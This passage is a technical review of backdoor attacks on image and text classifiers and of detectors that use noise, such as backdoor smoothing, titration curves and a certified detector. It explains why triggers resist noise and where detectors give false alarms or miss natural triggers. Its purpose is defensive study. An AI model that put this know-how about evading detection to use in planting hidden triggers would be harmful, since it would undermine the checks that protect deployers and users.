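In the 2020 version of the study, Grosse and colleagues concluded that backdoors are "underfit rather than overfit". The experiments are evidence against the idea that a backdoor is a narrow pocket fitted tightly around the poisoned training images. They used triggered test images that the networks had never seen, and such a pocket would not have kept predictions stable on new images.

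Underfitting is a stronger claim, and the lower $W$ around training images makes it doubtful, because fitting particular examples closely can also make predictions steadier. The effect was clear enough that Grosse and colleagues proposed using $W$ to infer whether an image was in the training set, even if the model returns only its top class. A network trained by the first or second attacker has seen its trigger thousands of times, so it may well have memorised the trigger and still respond to it on any image.

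Yet the overfitted networks had a high average $W$, so the average over a network and the value at one well-fitted point can evidently move in opposite directions. The later name, backdoor smoothing, is therefore safer than the original conclusion, because it describes the measured effect without implying how the network learned it.

### Patterns that nobody planted

A low $W_\sigma$ would be stronger evidence of a backdoor if only planted triggers produced it. Grosse and colleagues tested whether two kinds of pattern that an attacker can compute after training also produce it.

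Grosse and colleagues first tried universal adversarial perturbations, which do not target a particular class. On Fashion-MNIST, the three tests had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.47 for telling perturbed images from clean ones, which is close to guessing. On CIFAR-10, two tests scored 0.41 and 0.49, but Levene's test scored 0.05. They concluded that perturbed images are no smoother than clean ones. However, an AUC of 0.05 is far from chance and means that Levene's test almost always ranked the perturbed batch as less suspicious than the clean comparison. This is harmless for a defender worried about false alarms, but it would be odd if the two kinds of image behaved alike.

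Patterns from Neural Cleanse gave the opposite result. For a given class $t$, Wang and colleagues search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\,F((1-m)\,x+m\,p)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss. The second term keeps the pattern small, and they adjust its weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class $t$. Grosse and colleagues ran the search for every class, on clean networks as well as backdoored ones, and added each resulting pattern to 25 test images. The test flagged all of them, with the same very low p-value. When they added the patterns to training images that had played no part in the search, every image went to the intended class.

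A clean network thus contains patterns that keep its prediction fixed under noise, and one can find such a pattern for any class. Universal perturbations and Neural Cleanse patterns both come from searching a trained network, but only Neural Cleanse requires the pattern to send all images to one class. This requirement seems to matter more for $W_\sigma$ than whether someone planted the pattern. Universal perturbations aimed at a single class would be a good test of this.

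How much the false alarms matter depends on the task. In input-level detection they may be welcome, because a photograph is very unlikely to contain an optimised pattern by accident, and someone who submits one is probably attacking the model. In model-level detection they are a problem. A defender could not use $W_\sigma$ to confirm that a candidate found by Neural Cleanse is a genuine trigger, because every candidate would pass. Wang and colleagues rely on the size of the pattern instead, but on a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes they still flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor, along with the one that did.

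### Triggers that arise on their own

Similar patterns exist in models trained and published in good faith. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 such models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers. They looked for "natural backdoors", which they define as fixed changes to the input that make the model misclassify most inputs but leave those inputs recognisable to a person. They counted a pattern only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding planted attack. They found 315 in total, with at least one in every model.

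A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best patches had an average success rate of 88%. In a classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Not every kind of trigger had a natural counterpart, as patterns that imitate a warping trigger succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average. The definition is broad enough to include triggers that cover half the picture with half of another picture, which unsurprisingly almost always changed the class.

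Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the training data. They built four triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, then tried them on five others with different architectures. In most cases the triggers changed the predicted class of more than 70% of the images, apparently because the models had learned the same superficial regularities from the same photographs. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written at the end of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They warn that such flaws, which they call natural Trojans, blur the distinction between an attacked model and a merely flawed one, and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

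Other researchers had less success finding small triggers in clean models. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) describes a search for the patterns a network associates with each class. A pattern the size of the planted trigger was highly predictive in a backdoored network but had almost no effect in a clean 50-layer one, although larger class patterns from clean networks could serve as triggers. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), the best of four constructed triggers worked on every test image in each of eight backdoored networks from the TrojAI programme. Two clean networks still classified more than half of the patched images correctly, and the method also worked poorly on clean ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues optimised the shape and content of their patterns directly against each clean model, so it makes sense that they found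 more. The number of natural triggers found depends on the search method and the pattern size allowed.

One should therefore be cautious about declaring a model free of such patterns. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied their planted triggers to clean networks and got success rates close to chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. This shows only that the networks did not respond to those particular triggers, though the paper took it as confirmation that clean networks have no inherent backdoor region.

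In their backdoored networks, many patterns besides the planted trigger also activated the backdoor. They estimated the direction in which the planted trigger shifts the network's internal features, then searched for other small image changes that shift them the same way. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the search succeeded for 99.8% of images without changing any pixel value by more than 32 of 255 levels. They computed a separate change for each image, so these alternative triggers are closer to adversarial examples than to a reusable patch. Still, if they also keep the prediction stable under noise, a low $W_\sigma$ on a backdoored model would not show that the input contains the attacker's trigger.

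It remains unclear whether natural triggers have a low $W_\sigma$, although the Neural Cleanse patterns that Grosse and colleagues extracted from clean networks did. In a related test, Tao and colleagues applied STRIP, the image-blending detector, to patches that work on images of every class. With its threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed at least 20% of the patched images on 17 of 20 ImageNet classifiers. It failed on every model for natural triggers that alter the style of the whole picture.

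Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use features the model has learned from ordinary images, and that these get lost among the features of the blended-in picture. Gaussian noise contains no features of other classes, so it may leave a natural trigger intact where blending does not. But the two studies also used different datasets and searches, and neither tested both noise and blending on the same patterns.

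Natural triggers are most troublesome for a defender who monitors inputs when they can occur innocently. Few people will submit an optimised patch by accident, but an honest film review may well contain the word "tomatoes", since a well-known review site is called Rotten Tomatoes.

### Accuracy, noise scale and replication

The CIFAR-10 networks in the later version of the Grosse study classified only about 60% of clean test images correctly, compared with 91.8% in the 2020 version. At that accuracy, many clean images probably lie close to a decision boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction. This raises $W_\sigma$ on clean images and makes triggered ones stand out more than they would in a network accurate enough to use. The Fashion-MNIST results are somewhat reassuring, because those networks were more accurate and $W_\sigma$ separated triggered from clean images at least as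 well. But those networks are much smaller than any in practical use, and the images are simpler.

Grosse and colleagues found the contrast between clean and triggered images strongest at large σ in the 2020 version, but at small σ in the later one. These findings don't necessarily conflict. If clean images lie closer to the decision boundary in a less accurate network, the contrast should peak at a smaller σ.

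All the triggers were patches, so the experiments give no direct evidence about faint overlays or warping.

Grosse and colleagues also became more cautious about how $W$ can be used. In 2020 they referred to "our detection mechanism". In the later text, published in *Computers & Security* in 2022, they propose neither an attack nor a defence, and they treat smoothness as an indication of a trigger, not proof. They add that false positives are not necessarily a problem, as long as nobody treats a smooth region as evidence of malicious intent.

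No other group seems to have published a replication. Some later work assumes that triggered inputs are stable. Abad and colleagues, for instance, assume that most small disturbances leave a triggered image in the target class, because a practical trigger has to survive resizing and JPEG compression. They make the same assumption about clean images and the correct class, so their argument gives no reason to expect a difference between the two. A direct replication with 250 clean and 250 triggered images, and 250 noisy copies of each, would take 125,000 queries, or less than 20 seconds per network at the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported. It could use CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary accuracy and report the AUC for single images, which would settle two of the main doubts about the original experiments.

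## Why a working trigger keeps the prediction fixed

A triggered input may differ from a clean image in only a few pixels, yet the network's prediction for it often stays the same when noise changes every pixel. This is partly because of what the network learns from poisoned images and partly because of the geometry of inputs with thousands of values.

### Many images, one label

In an all-to-one attack, the poisoned training images show cats, ships and lorries with the same trigger and the same target label, so the network learns to weight the trigger above everything else. Grosse and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a network in which "other features become irrelevant" when the trigger is present. If so, noise that garbles a cat's ears and fur should not change the prediction.

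If this account is right, triggers with a higher attack success rate should also give steadier predictions. Suppose that on clean images the target class trails the correct class by 6 logit units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the trigger raises the target by the same amount on every image. Raising it by 6 units gives a success rate of 50%. A success rate of 90% takes 8.6 units, and 99% takes 10.7, which puts the target ahead by 4.7 units on the average image. A trigger strong enough to work on images where the target trails furthest therefore gives the target a large lead on ordinary images, and noise has to erase that lead before the prediction changes.

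The negative correlation between attack success rate and $W_\sigma$ fits this prediction, although failed triggers could also have produced it. In the illustration, the margin grows even among images where the trigger succeeds, from about 1.6 units at a 50% success rate to 4.7 at 99%.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how the margin depends on the number of poisoned images. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave these the target label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied between models. The more poisoned images a model was trained on, the larger its margin for the target class on triggered images outside its training set, while margins on clean images did not change.

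The margin eventually stops growing. In another of their experiments, which poisoned 5% of the data, it was still growing in models that had seen about 750 poisoned images, but extra poisoned images made no difference to models that had seen about 1,250. None of these measurements involved noise, and a larger margin makes a prediction steadier only if the margin does not also become more sensitive to the input.

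Abad and colleagues took the internal features of 100 clean images in a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor and moved them step by step in the average direction of the trigger's effect. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the full shift, and to close to 100% after all of it. It stayed there when they extended the shift to 150%. Along this direction, noise would have to undo about 40% of the trigger's effect before the mean probability fell to 90%. The target probability varied considerably between images partway through the shift, but it was high for all of them by the end. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that triggered and clean inputs tended to activate more distinct sets of neurons in more effective attacks, which is consistent with this result.

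The network ignoring the rest of the picture cannot explain every case, though. In an all-to-all attack, the network still has to recognise the object, because the label depends on it. Noise that makes a shirt look like a coat should then change the prediction even if the trigger is intact. Yet when Grosse and colleagues tested the correlation on Fashion-MNIST with this kind of attack, successful triggers still tended to have a low $W_\sigma$.

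Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *Gradient Shaping* that learned triggers often tolerate noise better than the main task's features do, but that a backdoor can work without this tolerance.

### Why noise rarely cancels the trigger

A network that ignores the rest of the picture still has to recognise the trigger, and the noise changes the trigger too. A 3-by-3 colour patch covers 27 values, so on the 0-to-1 scale it can move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2. On CIFAR-10, noise at σ = 0.1 moves an image by about 5.5, which might seem enough to undo the trigger easily.

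But to undo the trigger, the noise has to point in the opposite direction, and in a space with 3,072 dimensions random noise almost never does. An idealised trigger detector makes this easy to calculate. Let $v$ be the change that the trigger makes to the image, and let the detector compute the linear score

$$s(x)=\frac{v\cdot x}{\lVert v\rVert_2}.$$

Adding the trigger raises the score by $\lVert v\rVert_2$. As with the distance from a flat boundary, noise changes it with a standard deviation of σ, whatever the size of the image. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

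$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sigma},$$

or 52 for the full-contrast patch at σ = 0.1. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the trigger. A noisy copy of the triggered image is typically $\sqrt{5.2^2+5.5^2}$, or about 7.6, away from the clean original, so the noise carries it further from the clean image instead of back towards it.

Weaker triggers tolerate less noise. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes less visible versions of a 3-by-3 pattern that change pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 out of 255. If the idealised detector responds once the score rises by half of $\lVert v\rVert_2$, noise hides the trigger with probability $\Phi(-\lVert v\rVert_2/2\sigma)$.

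| Change per value (of 255) | Length of $v$ | Ratio at σ = 0.1 | Hidden at σ = 0.1 | Hidden at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 5% | 29% |
| 32 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.06% | 14% |
| 64 | 1.30 | 13 | about 0 | 1.5% |
| 255 | 5.20 | 52 | about 0 | about 0 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured from a network. They show that a trigger's length matters more than its visibility. An overlay that changes all 3,072 values by only 8 levels has a length of about 1.7, which is greater than that of the patch that changes values by 64 levels. The detector can add up the overlay's many tiny changes while the noise in them averages out.

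The change a physical object makes to an image can have a very large length. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested ordinary objects as triggers on photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 60, or about 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale if the original pixel values run from 0 to 255. The attacks remained highly effective. An object that changes 3,000 values by 0.3 each would produce a change of length about 16, and a signal-to-noise ratio near 70 at that noise level.

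Abad and colleagues note an apparent contradiction in the idea that a triggered input keeps its prediction under noise. If a small change turns a clean image into a triggered one, the reverse change is equally small and restores the original prediction. The prediction therefore cannot stay fixed under every change of that size, but it only has to stay fixed under most of them. Abad and colleagues consider this impossible in a low-dimensional space but not unusual in a high-dimensional one.

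*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a general version of this for classifiers with flat boundaries. If an input has $d$ values and lies at distance $r$ from the nearest boundary, random noise must have a length on the order of $\sqrt{d}\,r$ to change its class. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so an image only 0.1 from the boundary typically withstands random noise with a length of around 5.5. If someone can choose the noise freely within a random 1% of the dimensions, a length of only ten times the boundary distance is enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the same square-root scaling for Gaussian noise and several kinds of uniform noise.

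Clean images get the same benefit from high dimensions, so triggered inputs must also be further from the boundary to be steadier. A clean image that changes class in 1% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.1 is only about 0.23 from a flat boundary, whereas in the idealised detector an image with the full-contrast patch is 2.6 past the threshold. The attacker can create this larger distance by choosing a trigger that is large, identical every time and unlike anything else in the data, while the details that separate a cat from a dog may be faint.

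### Where real networks differ from the linear detector

A real network may rely on only part of the trigger, such as one corner of the patch, which lowers the ratio $\lVert v\rVert_2/\sigma$. The noise may also disturb other features that affect the logits. Photographs differ from one another in the direction of $v$, and the ratio does not include this variation.

However the network works, the ratio still limits what a trigger can do. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that applies to the vote share of any classifier under Gaussian noise. If $p_t(x)$ is the target's vote share before the attacker adds the trigger, then

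$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p_t(x+v)\big)\le\Phi^{-1}\big(p_t(x)\big)+\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. Suppose the target gets 1% of the votes on a clean image at σ = 0.1. With the 16-level patch, it can then get at most 82%. No training method can make that trigger keep the prediction fixed for 99% of the noisy copies. For the full-contrast patch, the limit is so close to 100% that it excludes nothing.

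The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also covers curved boundaries, but only if they bend very little. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary while staying on one side of it. For random noise on CIFAR-10, the radius of this ball must be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary, which would be hard to verify for a deep network. But in their experiments, the predicted tolerance was very accurate for several networks and datasets. Ford and colleagues found the largest departure from the linear relation in a network trained on adversarial examples. Its boundaries were further away than the relation predicted from its errors under noise.

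Backdoors may even make the flat approximation more accurate. *Odyssey* (2020), a study of backdoored models and how to detect them, reports that the directions perpendicular to the boundary near different images are more closely aligned in backdoored models than in clean ones, so a single flat boundary better describes the surroundings of many images. Like the linear detector, real backdoors also don't require an exact match to the trigger. *UNICORN* (2023), which reconstructs triggers from trained models, found that patterns similar to the planted trigger activate the backdoor too.

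### What a high vote share guarantees

The vote shares behind $W_\sigma$ also give a guaranteed distance, through randomized smoothing, the method for which Cohen and colleagues developed their sampling routine. A smoothed classifier assigns to $x$ whichever class wins the vote among its noisy copies. If the winning class has a share $p$ above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input within the radius

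$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

To derive this, suppose someone shifts the input by $\delta$ and ask how low the winner's share could fall. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with share $p$ at $x$, a linear one with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ loses the most votes. Its share after the shift is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which requires $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more than two classes, the runner-up may have fewer than $1-p$ of the votes, and the exact radius is then larger. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the simpler formula as a slightly looser bound.

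At σ = 0.1, a share of 99% gives a radius of 0.23, and 99.9% gives 0.31. The usual procedure, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes it, puts a lower confidence bound on the share into the formula, which keeps the radius finite even when the vote is unanimous. For 250 unanimous copies, this bound is 98.8% at 95% confidence, so the radius is about 0.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only 0.38 at 99.9% confidence.

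The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network. A carefully chosen change much smaller than $R$ may still alter the network's prediction, as long as most noisy copies of the changed input keep the old class. A steady vote therefore shows that the prediction stays the same in most directions around the input, but not necessarily in all of them.

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) compared approximate radii for clean and triggered inputs. They trained a separate network for each of six triggers on each of five datasets, and used 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each comparison. The table gives the clean average and the range of averages across the six triggers.

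| Dataset | Clean | Lowest triggered average | Highest triggered average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.308 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.893 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.308 | 0.239 | 0.882 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.255 | 0.651 | 0.893 |
| Flowers102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 20 to 60 times larger for triggered images than for clean ones. Among the triggers, a faint Hello Kitty overlay had the lowest average. A radius of 0.893 recurs on four datasets, with almost no variation between images, so it is probably the largest that the procedure could return. Images with the strongest triggers may therefore be further from the decision boundary than the table shows.

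These results extend backdoor smoothing to more triggers and datasets, but they don't explain it, because the radii come from predictions under Gaussian noise. An independent test has to find the boundary another way. Rajabi and colleagues built a detector that does this by searching for the smallest adversarial change that alters the prediction. It flags inputs for which the size of that change is unusual.

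The detector's score is the harmonic mean of the share of triggered inputs caught and the share of clean inputs passed. On CIFAR-10 it was between 0.77 and 0.94, depending on the trigger and the search method. Triggered inputs evidently differ from clean ones in their distance from the boundary. But the detector also flags unusually small distances, so the score alone does not show that triggered inputs are always further away.

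The score for a white square on the flower photographs fell to 0.08 or 0.09 when the detector used gradients to search for the boundary. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the clean sample included white flowers, which would make the square less unusual.

### Tolerance and the statistical footprint of a backdoor

A backdoor that responds to many variations of its trigger changes the model's behaviour on more inputs, which might make it easier to find. Researchers at Indiana University tried to make this precise in an analysis in the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues. They compared the distribution of inputs and outputs for the model's ordinary task with the distribution for the backdoored model. The "task distance" $d$ between the two is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases. In their analysis, a larger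 task distance makes a backdoor easier to detect.

Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $\Pr(B)$ its probability under the ordinary task. Three other quantities matter:

- β is the probability of triggered inputs in the backdoor distribution, divided by $\Pr(B)$.
- κ is $\Pr(B)$ divided by the probability of the triggered versions in ordinary data, and it is very large for a pattern that hardly ever occurs naturally.
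- Δ measures how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ between the two distributions.

If κβ is at least 1, then

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

When the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary data, the two bounds are nearly equal. The task distance is larger when the trigger works on more inputs. With β = 0.1, for example, it is about 0.048 if the trigger works on half of all inputs and 0.083 if it works on 90%.

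The next step in the analysis is a verbal argument, not part of the theorem, that a more tolerant trigger has a larger $\Pr(B)$ because slight variations of it still activate the backdoor. This is open to question because $B$ contains the images on which the trigger works, whereas tolerance concerns how many variations of the trigger work on a given image. A trigger could work on every image but only in its exact form, which would give it a large $\Pr(B)$ and little tolerance. Tolerance and $\Pr(B)$ plausibly increase together in most cases, since a strong response to the trigger increases both, but the bound alone does not prove that a noise-tolerant backdoor is easier to detect.

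### Strong natural features have the same effect

All of these explanations also apply to features that nobody planted, so a steady prediction does not prove that there is a trigger. If $v$ is the change that a tennis ball makes to a photograph, the ratio $\lVert v\rVert_2/\sigma$ applies just as it does to a planted patch. Training on tennis balls in many settings, always with the same label, also encourages a network to rely on the ball and ignore the background.

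Khaddaj and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger without any change to the training data, and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same on CIFAR-10. They conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a feature already in the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

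This does not make detection hopeless, because defenders usually know something about their data. A hat is a suspicious reason for calling a dog a cat, even if it is a common object. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves propose an assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If $g(k)$ is the average margin on images with a given feature when $k$ training images contain it, they define the feature's strength as

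$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the benefit of one more example. Their method looks for the group of training images that share the strongest feature and removes them. They checked the assumption in eight experiments by using the estimated strength to pick out the poisoned images. The AUC was at least 0.97 in seven of them but only 0.61 in the other, the 5% attack in which the margin had stopped growing. When they trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half, it rose to 0.99.

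That failure shows how strength in this sense differs from stability under noise. Once a network has learned a trigger thoroughly, another example adds almost nothing, so $s(k)$ is close to zero, but the margin $g(k)$ is at its highest and the prediction should be very steady. The same is true of a natural feature that appears in thousands of training images. $W_\sigma$ reflects how stable the model's prediction is now, not whether that stability came from poisoned or clean images.

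A defender who relies on $W_\sigma$ therefore assumes that the trigger dominates a prediction more than the natural features of clean images do. The radii that Rajabi and colleagues measured support this for CIFAR-10, but less so for traffic signs. Traffic signs have bold shapes and strong colours so that drivers can recognise them in poor conditions, and these features may also help a network recognise them under noise. The clean signs had an average radius of 0.308 with a standard deviation of 0.326, so the predictions for some must have been far steadier than average. For the faintest of the six triggers, triggered signs had an average radius of 0.239, smaller than that of clean signs.

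## Noise tests that judge a whole model

Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered input on which to measure $W_\sigma$. But a backdoor can also change how the model responds to noise added to clean images, or to noise alone. Several detectors use these changes to judge a model before it is deployed.

### Titration curves

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, a revised version of the paper that gave the small-noise formula, borrow a procedure from chemistry. In a titration, a chemist adds a known solution little by little and notes when a reaction occurs. Erichson and colleagues add more and more noise to images and note how often the network is confident. For a noise scale σ and a confidence threshold γ, the titration score is the share of noisy images whose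 top class has a probability above γ:

$$T_\sigma^\gamma=\frac{\#\{x:\max_k q_k(x+\sigma\eta)>\gamma\}}{\#\{x\}} .$$

The titration curve is a plot of $T$ against σ. The score does not depend on which class the network is confident about, while $W_\sigma$ counts classes regardless of confidence. The "sink" effect links the two in a backdoored network. Erichson and colleagues saw this effect in their small digit classifier, where strong noise drew clean inputs towards the target class. The same noise had little effect in a clean network.

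For each combination of dataset and architecture, they compared one clean network with two to five backdoored with a patch trigger. The table gives the scores at γ = 0.99.

| Dataset and network | σ | $T$, clean | $T$, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet | 4 | 3.8% | 55–95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 0.6% | 89–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0% | 77–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0% | 97–99.9% |
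| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.1% | 37–99.9% |

The low value for PyramidNet comes from a network whose target was class 3. Two other PyramidNets, with different target classes, scored 99.9%, although the trigger worked on 99.8% of images in all three, so the strength of the sink depends on something besides the attack success rate. All 15 networks with a watermark spread over the whole picture as the trigger scored 100%, including CIFAR-10 ResNets in which the watermark worked on only 82% to 85% of images.

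The test doesn't need real images. When Erichson and colleagues fed the networks pure noise, the curves hardly changed. That makes sense at σ = 10, since on a 0-to-1 scale the noise is ten times the difference between black and white, so it hides the picture completely. Each score took less than two seconds to compute, compared with the 1.3 hours they quote for Neural Cleanse.

These results show that the effect exists, but they give little evidence of how often the test would be wrong. Five clean networks are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Erichson and colleagues also picked each σ after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed most, which a defender with a single unknown model cannot do. The right value is hard to guess, as it was 6 for one CIFAR-100 network and 100 for another. Lowering the threshold γ from 0.99 to 0.95 also raises the clean ResNet's score from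 0.6% to 18.9%. A clean ResNet's score grew with σ early in training and became less sensitive to noise only later, so a poorly trained clean model might look suspicious.

In its favour, the titration score closely followed whether the backdoor worked. Erichson and colleagues made the trigger fainter while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. Below a certain intensity, the network no longer learned the trigger, and both the attack success rate and the titration score fell sharply.

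Noise also helped find the trigger. The gradients of the logits, computed at noisy images, had their largest values on the pixels of the patch. This step needs access to the network's gradients, while the titration score needs only its output probabilities.

### Why both findings about noise can be true

Erichson and colleagues call backdoored networks "more sensitive to input noise", while Grosse and colleagues found that predictions on triggered inputs were less sensitive to it. Both can be right, because they added noise to different inputs. Erichson and colleagues' titration experiments use clean images or no image at all, with σ between 4 and 100. Low $W_\sigma$ occurs on triggered images, at noise scales typically well below 1.

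A large target-class region of input space would explain both results. Moderate noise would rarely move a triggered image out of the region because the image would lie deep inside it, while enough noise would move a clean image in from outside.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, drew maps that show such a region. They laid a plane through three clean images, extended it well beyond them, and coloured each point by the class the model predicted there. In backdoored models, the areas belonging to the three images shrank and the target class filled much of the space around them. They saw this on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with seven kinds of attack. Their detector computes an entropy from the share of the map that each class occupies, and a low value suggests a backdoor. The calculation resembles $W_\sigma$, but the points come from a regular grid instead of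 random noise, and the map covers the surroundings of three clean images instead of one suspicious input.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes two similar earlier findings about adversarial changes to the inputs of backdoored models. Changes computed to make the model misclassify a clean image lead disproportionately often to the target class, and changing the prediction for a triggered image takes many more steps than for a clean one. These findings show that the target class's region is close to clean images in some directions, but because the changes aren't random, they don't show how often random noise would reach that region.

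The shape of the region matters as well as its size. Suppose its boundary is flat and lies at distance 3 from a clean image. Noise then moves the image into the region with probability $\Phi(-3/\sigma)$, which is practically zero at σ = 0.15, 0.1% at σ = 1 and 38% at σ = 10. The probability stays below 50% for any σ. So if most of the confident predictions belong to the target class, a titration score near 100% requires the region to surround clean images on most sides, as it does in the maps of Su and colleagues. The same calculation suggests that noise at σ = 0.15 was too small to reach the region, which would explain why $W_\sigma$ on clean images did not distinguish backdoored networks from ordinary ones at that noise level.

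This explanation fits the evidence, but neither Grosse and colleagues nor Erichson and colleagues measured both effects in the same networks. Doing so over the whole range of σ would test the explanation directly.

### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents the Certified Backdoor Detector, which tests a whole model and comes with a proof of which attacks it will always detect. Suppose a trigger changes an image only slightly, and the model assigns most noisy copies of the triggered image to the target class. Because the clean image is close to the triggered one, the model must also assign a good part of the clean image's noisy copies to the target class. If this happens for images of every class, the effect should be measurable without the trigger.

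They define three quantities:

- The local probability vector of an image is its list of vote shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$ under Gaussian noise, the same shares that go into $W_\sigma$.
- The trigger robustness of an image is the target class's vote share after the attacker adds the trigger. The lowest value among the images used is π.
- The local dominant probability, or LDP, describes the whole model. The defender takes one correctly classified image $x_k$ from each of the $K$ classes, averages their vote shares and picks the largest average:

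$$\mathrm{LDP}=\max_j\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_j(x_k).$$

If a model with four classes is tested on one image from each class and noise never changes a prediction, every class has an average share of a quarter and the LDP is 0.25, its minimum. $W_\sigma$ is then zero for each image, even though nothing is wrong with the model. If class 4 is instead the target of a backdoor, and noise sends 60% of the copies of the other three images there, the average share of class 4 is $(3\times0.6+1)/4=0.7$. A high LDP means that noise is moving predictions for images from different classes to the same class.

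Clean models also have a higher LDP when σ is large, so the defender needs a baseline. Xiang and colleagues train $N$ "shadow" models, which are clean models of the same design trained on the defender's own small set of images, and compute the LDP of each. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the detector flags the suspect model if its LDP is above the 95th smallest of these values.

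Because the shadow models are trained on so little data, a few of them have very high LDPs, which push the threshold up. The defender can ignore the $m$ largest values. With $m=20$, the threshold drops to the 76th smallest of the 100 LDPs. Xiang and colleagues write β for the ignored share $m/N$, which is 0.2 here.

Ignoring values makes the test more sensitive but risks false alarms. If clean models had the same distribution of LDPs as the shadow models, this setting would flag about a quarter of them. Xiang and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in practice because real models are trained on more data, which usually lowers their LDP. At β = 0.2, the detector flagged no clean models on traffic signs (GTSRB) or house numbers (SVHN), but it flagged 25% on CIFAR-10, where the better training of real models seems not to have reduced false alarms.

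To choose σ, Xiang and colleagues start with noise too weak to change any of the shadow models' predictions. They then increase it until, on average, fewer than 10% of an image's noisy copies are still assigned its class. This gives σ = 1.15 for GTSRB, 0.39 for SVHN and 1.14 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, 10% is the accuracy of random guessing, so the noise has removed nearly everything the shadow models could recognise. The measurement is thus closer to titration than to $W_\sigma$. Xiang and colleagues warn that if σ is too large, the LDP of clean models may approach 1, and it no longer describes anything "local".

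### What the proof covers

Let $s$ be the alarm threshold from the shadow models, and let Δ be the greatest distance, in the ℓ2 norm, that the trigger moves any of the $K$ images. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

$$\Delta<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right).$$

The proof uses the worst case that Cohen and colleagues derived for randomized smoothing. Around each triggered image, the target class has a vote share of at least π. Removing the trigger shifts the image by at most Δ, which can lower that share to no less than

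$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

This limit holds for each of the $K$ clean images, so it also holds for their average. The LDP is at least that average. Requiring the limit to exceed $s$ and solving for Δ gives the condition.

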